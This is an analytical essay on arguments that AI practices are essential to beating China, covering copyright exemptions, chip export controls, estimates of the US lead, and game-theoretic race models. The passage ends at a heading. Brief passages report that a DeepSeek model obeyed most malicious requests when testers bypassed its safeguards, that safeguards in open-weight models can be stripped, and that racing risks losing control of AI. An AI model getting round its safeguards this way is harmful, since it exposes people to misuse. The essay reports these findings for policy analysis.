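# Indispensability and national-competitiveness arguments in AI policy, and how to evaluate them

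## What is claimed when a practice is called essential to winning or surviving?

An indispensability argument is a claim that a goal is out of reach unless the law allows a particular practice. A competitiveness argument is a claim that a rule would cause a country or company to lose its position relative to a rival. In debates about artificial intelligence, people usually make the two arguments together, and usually to support either an exemption from a rule that binds others or a decision not to make the rule at all. AI companies, trade associations and politicians have made these arguments about copyright, safety rules, power plants, pollution permits and computer chip exports. The rival is nearly always China.

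In March 2025, OpenAI responded to the White House's call for ideas for a national AI Action Plan with a submission from Chris Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs. Part of it dealt with fair use, the US copyright defence that permits some copying without permission or payment. OpenAI and its competitors train their models on enormous amounts of text, much of it copyrighted, and fair use is their legal ground for not paying. Lehane gave a conditional warning that if Chinese developers have unfettered access to data and American companies have no fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over", and America has lost.

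### The parts of the argument

To get from that warning to a policy, a reader needs four premises:

1. The United States should stay ahead of China in AI.
2. American developers train their models on copyrighted work without permission or payment.
3. Unless the law lets them go on doing so, the United States will not stay ahead.
4. Staying ahead matters more than the harm this does to writers, artists and publishers.

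Someone who calls a practice essential to winning or surviving names a goal and a practice, claims that the goal requires the practice, and judges that the goal outweighs the harm. A critic can reject any of these, and it matters which, because they call for different evidence. The goal is a political choice, though people also dispute whether there is a race to win. The claim of necessity is a prediction that evidence can support or undermine. The judgement about harm requires an estimate of the harm.

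Lehane's letter addressed both sides of that judgement. It gave the goal more weight by arguing that fair use is a matter of national security as well as competitiveness. It gave the harm less weight by arguing that training creates something new without eroding the commercial value of the originals, and that strict copyright at home would do little for creators because Chinese developers would copy their work anyway. The letter is right that refusing American companies an exemption would not stop a laboratory in Hangzhou, but the refusal could still decide whether American companies pay for what they use, which is most of what creators are asking for.

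Elsewhere in the letter, Lehane used the same goal to support other requests. He asked for relief from state AI laws, counting 781 proposed bills, and suggested a national security waiver from the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies review the environmental effects of their decisions. Someone who agrees that America should lead has accepted one premise of three different arguments, but each argument's other premises still need their own support.

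### Four strengths of "necessary"

Most of the trouble is in the word "necessary" and similar words such as "essential", "vital" and "must". Whoever asks for the exemption may mean that the goal is impossible without the practice, that the result would be much worse, that progress would be slower, or only that it would cost more. These claims need very different amounts of proof. A company can use a price list to show that a leading model would cost more without free copying, but to show that the model would be impossible, it has to rule out licences, works out of copyright, government records, mixtures of these, and any other way of getting the data.

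Advocates can easily assert the strong claim while supporting only the weak one, as Lehane does in the OpenAI letter. He concludes that the race would be over, but his supporting statements are about quality, speed and cost. He writes that Chinese access to copyrighted data "will improve their models" and that American labs would be at a "comparative disadvantage". European opt-outs, which let rights holders withhold their work from training, make data less predictable and so hinder newcomers "with limited budgets", and foreign copyright regimes risk "slowing our rate of progress". Lehane doesn't estimate how much worse a model would be if its developer used only licensed and public material. He also suggests an alternative, more access to government-held data, which he says would be "particularly important" if copyright rules tightened. The strong claim could still be true. Whether developers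 need free use of copyrighted work is a factual question, and there is evidence on it, but not in the letter.

A weak claim supports a strong one only if you add another fact. For example, a rule that slows developers down can make success impossible if there is a deadline. In December 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, put the best American models about six months ahead of China's, according to the transcript in CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). If that is right, a rule that delayed American developers by three weeks would shorten the lead, while one that delayed them by a year would end it. A lobbyist could truthfully say that either rule "slows American AI", so evaluating the claim requires an estimate of the delay.

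A practice that is more expensive becomes impossible when the claimant can't pay for it, so it matters who the claimant is. Lehane's newcomers with limited budgets might well go out of business if they had to buy licences, while OpenAI, Google and the other large companies paid and kept operating.

### Company, industry, country

A company's survival, an industry's health and a country's position are different things, but people who call a practice essential often move from one to another without saying so. In August 2025, TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, and four other associations filed a brief with a federal appeals court (TechNet, 2025). Authors had sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over what Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC* describes as millions of pirated books, and a judge had let them sue as a class. In one sentence of the brief, the associations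 extend the harm they attribute to that ruling from one AI company to the "entire fledgling AI industry" and then to American competitiveness.

An argument that moves from a company to its industry to the country needs support for each step. A company can fail while its industry thrives, since competitors pick up its customers and engineers. An industry can make a great deal of money while the country's position gets worse, which is what critics say about selling chips to China. The trade groups did support the step from company to industry, arguing that other developers would face the same kind of suit and that investors would stay away from all of them. Their support for the step from industry to country is weaker. They cited $53.6 billion of venture capital for American generative-AI firms between 2019 and 2024, against $6.8 billion in Europe. Those figures show where the money had gone,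 but not how much would leave after one adverse ruling or how China would gain from it.

The company-level claim was that Anthropic and its industry faced "ruinous" liability. The trade groups multiplied the statutory maximum of $150,000 per work by up to seven million claimants to get a little over $1 trillion, so both numbers were upper limits. They correctly predicted that the pressure would force a settlement; Hogan Lovells lists the case as in settlement. There is less evidence of the chill on investment. Less than four weeks after the brief, the press reported that Anthropic had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security, cites that report in testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). A defender of the brief could reasonably reply, still at the company level, that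 the prospect of settlement had calmed investors or that a smaller firm would have failed.

Huang has made the same argument from the company's side. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported him saying that China would soon be a $50 billion market and that it would be a "tremendous loss" not to serve it "as an American company". That loss would fall first on Nvidia. At the CSIS event, Huang connected Nvidia's sales to military strength: sales abroad pay for research, research keeps the American technology industry the mightiest in the world, and a rich country can afford the mightiest military. Each step may be true, but the more steps there are between Nvidia's revenue and military strength, the more Huang needs to show how much of the benefit carries through each one, and he gave no figures.

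Politicians sometimes accept a national goal without accepting that a company is indispensable to it. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, says that losing the AI race "is not an option". But he also tells Huang that the "only indispensable matter is the sovereignty and security of this country", however indispensable anyone thinks Huang is. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accuses Huang of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security.

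### The difference an exemption makes

What a government needs to know is how much the exemption itself changes. Define the difference an exemption makes as

*D* = *p*(goal, with the exemption) − *p*(goal, without it, using the best alternative)

where *p* is the chance of reaching the goal. The second term is the counterfactual: what would happen if the government refused and the claimant then did the next best thing. "Impossible without it" amounts to saying that the second term is zero. "Dearer" leaves the two terms nearly equal, and the effect turns up in somebody's budget instead.

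Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has a 70% chance of leading in AI five years from now if its developers may train on copyrighted work for free. A developer tells the legislature that without such work the chance is 10%, a gap of 60 points. But the 10% applies only if developers lose the copyrighted work and put nothing in its place. A sensible company would buy licences for the most useful material and make more use of public-domain and government text. If that gives the country a 66% chance, *D* is 4 points.

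Suppose leading is worth 1,000 units and the harm to authors, minus what the exemption saves developers, is 50. On the developer's figures, the exemption is worth 0.60 × 1,000 = 600, far more than the harm. On the corrected figures, it is worth 0.04 × 1,000 = 40, less than the harm. But if the harm were 30, the exemption would be worth more than the harm even though it raises the chance of leading by only 4 points. So showing that a claimant exaggerated doesn't settle the matter. If the goal is valuable enough, a small increase in the chance of reaching it can justify a real harm, and people who think AI leadership will shape the century can fairly say that this is such a case. But the value of leading is not evidence of how much the exemption improves the chance of leading.

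The first term matters too. If China's larger electricity supply, which worries both Huang and Chhabra, decided the contest, the chance of leading would be low with or without the exemption. A practice could then be strictly necessary and still be worth almost nothing.

### One goal, opposite policies

Agreeing that America should lead does little to settle which policy to adopt, as the debate over chip exports shows. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chhabra presented Anthropic's view of those controls to the Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025, and Huang presented Nvidia's the next day at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Both wanted America to lead, but they recommended opposite policies.

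Chhabra argues that leading in AI takes energy, talent and compute, the computing capacity that companies use to train and run models. China is investing heavily in all three and seriously lags only in compute. The best American-designed chips are around four times more capable than the best Chinese ones, and manufacturers make far more of them, probably about a hundred times as many. Access to chips and to the tools for making them is therefore the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Chhabra wants Washington to keep both Nvidia's Blackwell generation and the older but still powerful H200 out of China. Chhabra judges the controls by where America would be without them, not by whether they have been perfect. In May 2026 Anthropic called the controls "incredibly successful" and attributed the strength of Chinese models to talent, loopholes and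 the illicit copying of American models.

Huang starts from the same lead in chips, which he puts at several generations, but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that half the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and that if they cannot build on American chips, they will build a complete Chinese system, from chips to applications, and export it. Policymakers had expected China's industry to suffer when Nvidia left, but Huang said Chinese chipmaking has instead been doubling every year while the industry elsewhere grows by 20 to 30%. He told reporters in October 2025 that a policy that loses half the world's developers "hurts us more" (Malay Mail, 2025). On an earnings call that May, covered by GamesBeat, he said of AI computing power that the question was not whether China would have it: "It already does." In a CNN interview quoted by Notebookcheck, he objected that depriving someone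 of technology is "not a goal, it's a tactic". That distinction is sound, but it applies equally to selling chips, which is also a practice rather than a goal.

Chhabra and Huang disagree mainly about what China would do without American chips. Chhabra expects it to stay short of compute for years, while Huang expects it to make up the shortfall and come out stronger. They also mean different things by "leadership". Chhabra cares most about the gap between the best American and Chinese models. Huang's first principle, in written testimony to the Senate a year later (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*), is that America does best when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. Controls could both widen the gap in models and shrink the American share of the world's infrastructure. Both men would then be right about the effect they care about, and the government would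 have to choose between the two kinds of leadership.

Each position also suits the company behind it, because Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the labs that would buy them. Chhabra points out that Anthropic has put security ahead of near-term profit by refusing to serve Chinese-owned companies anywhere, which is some evidence of sincerity. A company's self-interest is a reason to ask it for proof, but doesn't show that its claim is false.

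Nvidia got part of what it wanted in January 2026, when the US government eased licensing for the H200 after months of lobbying by Huang. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then told investors that shipments had stopped, without explaining why, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that new export rules had come out the day before. It is too early to tell whether either forecast was wrong.

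### Who makes these arguments

The organisations that call a practice essential are mostly those that stand to gain from the exemption. Just Security compared the main responses to the White House's 2025 request and found worry about China in nearly all of them. OpenAI, Google and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted federal law to displace state laws, which is known as pre-emption. OpenAI and Google also wanted fair use protected. Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and warned that developers might otherwise move their training to authoritarian countries. Opponents in these disputes use similar language. The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 media organisations and wants AI companies to pay for licences, argued that a market without guardrails would undermine innovation.

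Rachel Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied how such claims reach legislators. Leach analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and fifteen hours of testimony. Industry witnesses repeatedly claimed that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in the service of American values, and senators took up these themes. Leach calls the last one "AI nationalism". William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who runs the AI company Deep Media, cautioned them against adopting Chinese-style regulation. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, wanted AI that would strengthen open markets and democracy against a Chinese system.

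The study is good evidence that these arguments circulated and that senators repeated them. It is weaker evidence of how common they were, because Leach quotes representative passages and doesn't count them. Leach's claim that the participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry also looks too strong. The text gives ten of sixteen, but the appendix lists all 21 witnesses and labels about half of them as industry, eight as technology industry alone and three as industry combined with something else.

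Leach observes that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable and also as so fragile that any but the lightest regulation would stall it. If AI will arrive whatever Congress does, refusing an exemption changes very little. Both claims can be true if AI is unstoppable worldwide but easy to drive out of any one country. That argument depends on where companies would go and how fast rivals would catch up, and witnesses who make it should give the senators evidence on both.

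## Is there a race with China, and can an exemption change who leads?

How fast a rival could catch up depends on what the two sides are trying to achieve. People use "AI race with China" to mean at least three different things, and an exemption that would matter a great deal in one kind of race would hardly matter in another.

Some people use "race" to mean a contest that one side can win outright. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect AI systems to take over most AI research. They think whoever gets there first will then improve faster than everyone else, so even a small lead will grow until the leader has superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and can easily disarm its rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and a prominent advocate of the view, thinks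 it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

Others use "race" to mean a contest that doesn't end. In *2028* (2026), its paper on American leadership, Anthropic warns that the word falsely implies a finish line. It describes a continuing competition over four things: how capable a country's models are, how widely the country uses them, whose technology the rest of the world runs on, and whether the country's politics stay stable through the economic upheaval.

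The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks invention matters less than either group supposes. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studied earlier industrial revolutions and found that the countries that gained most were those that spread a general-purpose technology throughout their economies. Germany led the chemical industry around 1900, but the United States trained far more mechanical engineers, put machine tools into more factories and pulled ahead. If AI follows that pattern, a laboratory's lead of a few months matters less than how many firms can make good use of last year's model. People who believe the race has a finish line would reply that AI, unlike machine tools, might design better versions of itself without human help.

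### The case for staying ahead

Anthropic makes the most detailed version of the case. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which limits how far they can go, and powerful AI could remove that limit. China's government already uses AI to censor speech and to watch ethnic minorities in Xinjiang. Anthropic's military argument is that a government that controls a model with a new capability can put it to use within weeks. Its example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and combines software vulnerabilities by itself. With the model's help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure.

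Anthropic also argues that a close race is bad for safety because it pushes companies to release models without proper testing and makes governments afraid to regulate. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. In one US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

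The paper recommends closing gaps in the chip export controls, stopping Chinese laboratories from copying American models, and promoting American AI abroad. Anthropic thinks the first two could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. None of the three exempts anyone from a safety rule, and the lead is meant partly to leave room for more safety work.

American officials often argue that the country should regulate AI less in order to lead in it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives examples. Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. In June 2026, David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation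 could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, calls the race "the most dangerous fiction". He writes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote him with approval in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and add further evidence. Neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. At least in public, China doesn't talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Washington has let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China, which a government racing to superintelligence would hardly do.

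Chinese officials and commentators use the language of competition. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in 2018 to take the high ground in core AI technologies, and the computer scientist Gao Wen describing AI in *People's Daily* as the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". At the United Nations in 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, presented China as the party under attack, accusing "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony". Companies have gone further than the state. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive has made artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most human work, the company's main objective.

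There is little public evidence of a state-led Chinese sprint to superintelligence, which supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's position, although Beijing makes its decisions in private and outsiders would not necessarily know. The United States and China do compete for markets, military uses and prestige, and leaders in both countries say so. China's "AI+" policy, which pushes AI into industry and government, fits Ding's description of the race better than Aschenbrenner's.

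### How large is the lead?

The most useful estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models are in months, because complying with a rule takes a developer time. Epoch AI, a research group, merges many benchmarks into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match American models' scores. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own suite of benchmarks. Britain's AI Security Institute compares leading open models, whose weights anyone can download, with older closed ones on hacking tasks. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports the institute's results.

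| Source | Comparison | Period | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models of each country, merged index | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months on average; 4 at the least, 14 at the most |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro against the frontier, suite of benchmarks | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| British institute, in Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, narrow hacking tasks | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
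| Sacks, in Moriarty | His own statement | June 2026 | 6 to 9 months |

Sacks's figure fits the measurements, but they are less precise than they look. Scores rise in jumps as companies release new models, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three ways to estimate the gap. Counting from the American model that scored just below the Chinese one overstates the gap, and counting from the one just above understates it. The third method is to draw smooth lines through both countries' scores and measure the gap between the lines.

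In Epoch AI's index figures to the end of 2025, the best American model scored 154.0 and the best Chinese one 145.3. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 8.7-point gap equals about seven and a half months of progress. But the uncertainty range for the Chinese model's score runs from 139.8 to 153.2, which is more than eleven months of progress. The conversion from points to months is also unstable. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed closed ones by 8 points and by four months on average, but at 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. The frontier may have been moving faster in 2026.

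Estimates in percentages give a much smaller lead. The 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%.

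These percentages are hard to interpret. The 1.7% gap that Stanford reported for February 2025 came from the Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous answers and the site turns their votes into ratings. The top ratings were then around 1,400, so the gap was about 24 points, which means that users preferred the American model about 53 times in 100. But the zero on that scale is arbitrary, and adding 1,000 to every rating would reduce the gap to 1% without changing any votes. Short chat questions also don't separate strong models well, since both answers are often good enough.

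The lead also depends on the task. In July 2026 Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3, which beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking of front-end coding. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world* (2026) concluded that it had "all but erased" the American lead. But when the British and American institutes tested it on offensive hacking, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That evidence is also limited, because CAISI estimated K3's hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. By late November, headlines again favored the American models, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months. Four to nine months is a reasonable estimate for the end of 2026, but it covers only models that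 outsiders can test. A company that holds back its strongest model may be further ahead.

### What a delay would cost

Suppose a rule slows the leading country's developers by *d* months. If the follower's progress had nothing to do with the leader's, the lead would shrink by *d*. But followers copy. Let *k* be the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader. When the leader pauses for *d* months, the follower loses *kd* months as well, and the lead shrinks by

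*d* − *kd* = *d*(1 − *k*)

With a lead of eight months, a delay of one month and *k* = 0.5, the lead falls to 7.5 months. With *k* = 0, it falls to 7 months. If *k* were 1, it would not fall at all, because the follower could make only the advances the leader had already made.

By the same formula, a rule would erase America's lead only if the delay it caused, *d*, reached the lead divided by (1 − *k*). Using Sacks's figure of six to nine months for the lead, the delay would have to be six to nine months if Chinese developers are fully independent, and 12 to 18 months if half their progress depends on American work. Someone who says that a rule would lose the race is therefore claiming that it would cause a long delay.

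There is decent evidence that *k* is above zero, but little evidence of how large it is. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of "distillation attacks", in which they open thousands of fraudulent accounts, collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them. It cites a Chinese state-owned outlet that called the practice a "back door" on which the laboratories depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut. Anthropic has an interest in making the accusation, but the outlet and the researcher don't obviously share that interest. Kimi K3's uneven results may be another sign. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the model's weakness at hacking. That would make sense if American models refuse to demonstrate hacking, because distillation couldn't then collect those answers.

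Some evidence suggests that *k* is not high. Anthropic itself credits Chinese laboratories with world-class talent. Abiri points to DeepSeek, which used clever engineering and less capable chips to match an OpenAI model in January 2025. The reported training cost was $6 million, although the total development cost was probably much higher.

Chinese laboratories' dependence on American chips, some of them smuggled and some rented in south-east Asia, should not count towards *k* here. A rule that makes OpenAI test a model for another month does not affect Nvidia's output, so only Chinese dependence on American models and research reduces the effect of the delay on the lead. This has an awkward consequence for Anthropic's programme. If Washington stopped the copying, the lead would grow, but *k* would fall towards zero, and each month of delay from an American safety rule would then shorten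 the lead by nearly a full month.

The formula assumes a one-time delay. A rule that permanently slowed American developers by a tenth would set them back 1.2 months every year, or 0.6 with *k* = 0.5, and would eventually erase any lead that nothing else was widening. The formula also gives every month of delay equal weight. If AI begins to do its own research, as proponents of the dominance doctrine predict, a month lost just before that point could matter far more than a month lost today.

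### Is a short lead worth the price?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that a country gains by dropping its safety rules to win the race only if three things are true. A burst of faster development after deregulation must produce a lasting lead, the rules must slow developers enough to matter, and being first must add more to national security than hurried, lightly governed AI takes away. The first and third conditions concern the race itself, and the second concerns the burden of the rules.

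Abiri argues that leads in AI do not last. The American advantage over China on the Chatbot Arena fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a standard test of mathematics problems, it fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 in a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and almost twelve times as much private investment. Methods leak through published models, security breaches and researchers who change jobs, and the same work becomes cheaper for followers.

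Abiri's evidence shows convincingly that each advance gets copied quickly, but not that the leader loses its place. Epoch's index, which measures the gap in time, has had an American model in front at every point since 2023, usually by about seven months. That is a durable lead, even though each advance is soon matched. Some of the convergence is an artefact, since two models that both score near the top of an old test can't be far apart on it. Abiri's series ends in February 2025 with a gap of 1.7%, while Stanford's next edition gave 2.7%. If the two editions measured the gap in the same way, it had stopped closing.

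Sacks and Abiri agree that the lead is short but draw opposite conclusions. Sacks thinks rules are dangerous because a short lead is easy to lose, while Abiri thinks a short lead brings too little benefit to justify giving up rules. Which of them is right depends on what a country can do with half a year. Abiri concedes that if a year's superiority brought decisive benefits, such as securing critical infrastructure or a breakthrough in defence, "the sacrifice might prove rational". This is a large concession, because proponents of the dominance doctrine expect a lead to bring decisive benefits. His argument works well against someone who wants a lead for general reasons such as prestige and trade, but much less well against Aschenbrenner.

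On the third assumption, Abiri takes the dangers in chronological order. In the near term he worries about disinformation, such as the fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved share prices in 2023. The remedies are labels that record where an image came from, disclosure duties and liability for platforms, all of which require law. This part of the argument is sound but proves less than it seems to. Those rules fall mainly on social media companies and hardly slow the training of a frontier model, so governments could keep them and still race.

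His argument about biological weapons comes closer to the trade-off. If models give non-experts the help that once required a state laboratory, a company that releases one without testing it endangers its own country, whichever country leads. The weak point of this argument is China's open models. Once a laboratory publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards, and the British and American testers found that Kimi K3 helped with hacking without refusing. An American testing rule would not cover it. Checks on who orders synthetic DNA, which Abiri also supports, would work whichever model a terrorist used and would cost AI developers almost nothing.

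Abiri is right that deregulation brings dangers, and advocates of racing rarely subtract them from the benefits. But he doesn't estimate the size of the dangers or the benefits, so his argument doesn't settle whether deregulation would be a net gain for a country that values being first very highly.

### What happens when everyone races

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the first counts. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

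A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

In a model with two teams that know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, and that level is also its chance of a good outcome if it wins. If it stays behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. So it will reduce its safety to overtake whenever *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader knows this and chooses a safety level no higher than Δ/*e*. With Δ = 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With half the enmity,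 the leader can choose 0.6 without being overtaken, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40%.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*). With *μ* and *e* both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. The risk also rises as *μ* gets smaller, meaning that cutting corners matters more relative to skill. Knowing more about capability can raise the risk too. The average gap between two teams in this example is one third, and if both teams know the gap, the average risk rises from 50% to 67%.

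Adding a safety rule to the two-team case gives advocates of exemptions their best theoretical support. Suppose the leading team's government requires safety of 0.5, still with Δ = 0.3 and full enmity. The follower can now win with safety just under 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises from 70% to about 80%. But if the same rule binds both teams, the follower can't go below 0.5, the leader can go up to 0.8 without losing, and the risk falls to 20%. So the model supports the claim that a strict unilateral rule would backfire, and it supports even more strongly an agreement that would make the exemption unnecessary. The model also leaves out copying, treats safety as a single variable and assumes that one winner takes everything, so its percentages aren't estimates of real risk.

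A bigger lead (Δ) makes the leader safer, and Aschenbrenner relies on this when he argues that America could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if the leader chooses to use its lead that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. They also doubt that China would do nothing while America reached superintelligence. A government that gives up safety rules to keep its lead is, at the least, putting off using that lead for safety.

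*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Those reasons assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. In that case, a rival that saw itself losing would have strong reason to attack or sabotage the leader first, so racing invites war. Each side would also have reason to skimp on making the system controllable, and losing control of a system strong enough to defeat a great power would be very dangerous. Finally, the few people in charge of such a system could use it against their own democracy.

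Katzke and Futerman conclude that the US and China face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that nobody race and races only out of fear that the other will. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. The remedy for a trust dilemma is assurance, mainly through agreements that each side can verify, and they think verification is feasible.

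The argument applies only to people who accept all of its premises. It doesn't apply to someone who, like Ding, expects AI to bring large but gradual advantages, though that view gives little reason to rush either. The argument has more trouble with someone who accepts the premises but thinks losing control is unlikely. For that person, winning alone may still be worth more than joint restraint, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma again. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how hard AI is to control.

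### "If we do not, they will"

The commonest reply to any proposed restraint is that China will go ahead anyway. It contains two different arguments, which don't sit well together.

"If we don't, they will" can support two different arguments. One is that refusing makes no difference, because the harm will happen whether or not we take part, so we may as well have the benefit. Lehane argues this way when he says Chinese developers would copy creators' work anyway. The other is that it makes an enormous difference who does it. In 2023 testimony quoted by Abiri, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that an American pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". An advocate can't make both arguments about the same harm. Who builds AI matters if the danger is that Beijing will misuse it. But if the danger is that nobody can control it, an American superintelligence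 is as bad as a Chinese one, and the prospect of China building one is a reason to negotiate.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the first argument in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his cases is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical or biological weapons on the grounds that somebody else would otherwise take it. Glover accepted that this excuse, when true, has force for anyone who judges acts by their results. But it is true less often than people think, because the replacement may be slower or less able, and a refusal can influence others.

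Glover also showed how the excuse fails when many people use it. A hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No single bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers are as hungry as they were after the first raid. Similarly, a government that grants many exemptions, each too small to matter, can do as much harm as if it had granted one large exemption.

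With AI, the claim that China will do it anyway is a prediction, and *k* measures how wrong it is. If half of China's progress depends on American models, then some of what China will do is possible only because America did it first. The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start once it believes that America is. An official who cites China's plans to justify dropping a rule should be able to say what those plans are, and whether they would change if the rule stayed.

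## Do AI developers need free use of copyrighted work?

The argument that competitors will do it anyway is easier to document for copyright than for other AI policies. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in a 2024 paper that they had used about a million e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library, to train a model. Meta downloaded the same library. American companies now argue that they will fall behind if they have to pay for work that Chinese laboratories take for free, but their earliest claims were mainly about what the technology required.

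In October 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US Copyright Office that making AI developers bear the cost of copyright liability would "either kill or significantly hamper" their work. Killing that work and hampering it are very different outcomes. That December, OpenAI made the stronger claim in written evidence to a House of Lords committee. It wrote that training today's leading models without copyrighted material would be "impossible" because copyright covers almost every kind of human expression. It added that a model trained only on books and drawings more than a century old might be an interesting experiment but would not meet people's needs. OpenAI didn't convince the committee, which reported in February 2024 that technology firms should not use creators' work commercially without permission or payment.

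OpenAI's claim that leading models can't be trained without copyrighted work is probably true if taken literally, but it doesn't support an exemption. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes something down. It covers Wikipedia articles, which anyone may use under the terms of an open licence, and Associated Press news stories, for which the agency had sold OpenAI a licence five months before the claim. To justify free use, OpenAI would have to show that nobody can train a leading model without *unlicensed* work.

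The US government has since made a weaker claim. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement in the copyright suits against OpenAI. According to *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026), it argued that requiring "paid licensing" would put American AI companies "at a competitive disadvantage". Whether this is true depends on how good a model developers can train without unlicensed work, what the work would cost to license, and whether countries that let developers use it for free have done better.

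### Training on text that anyone may use

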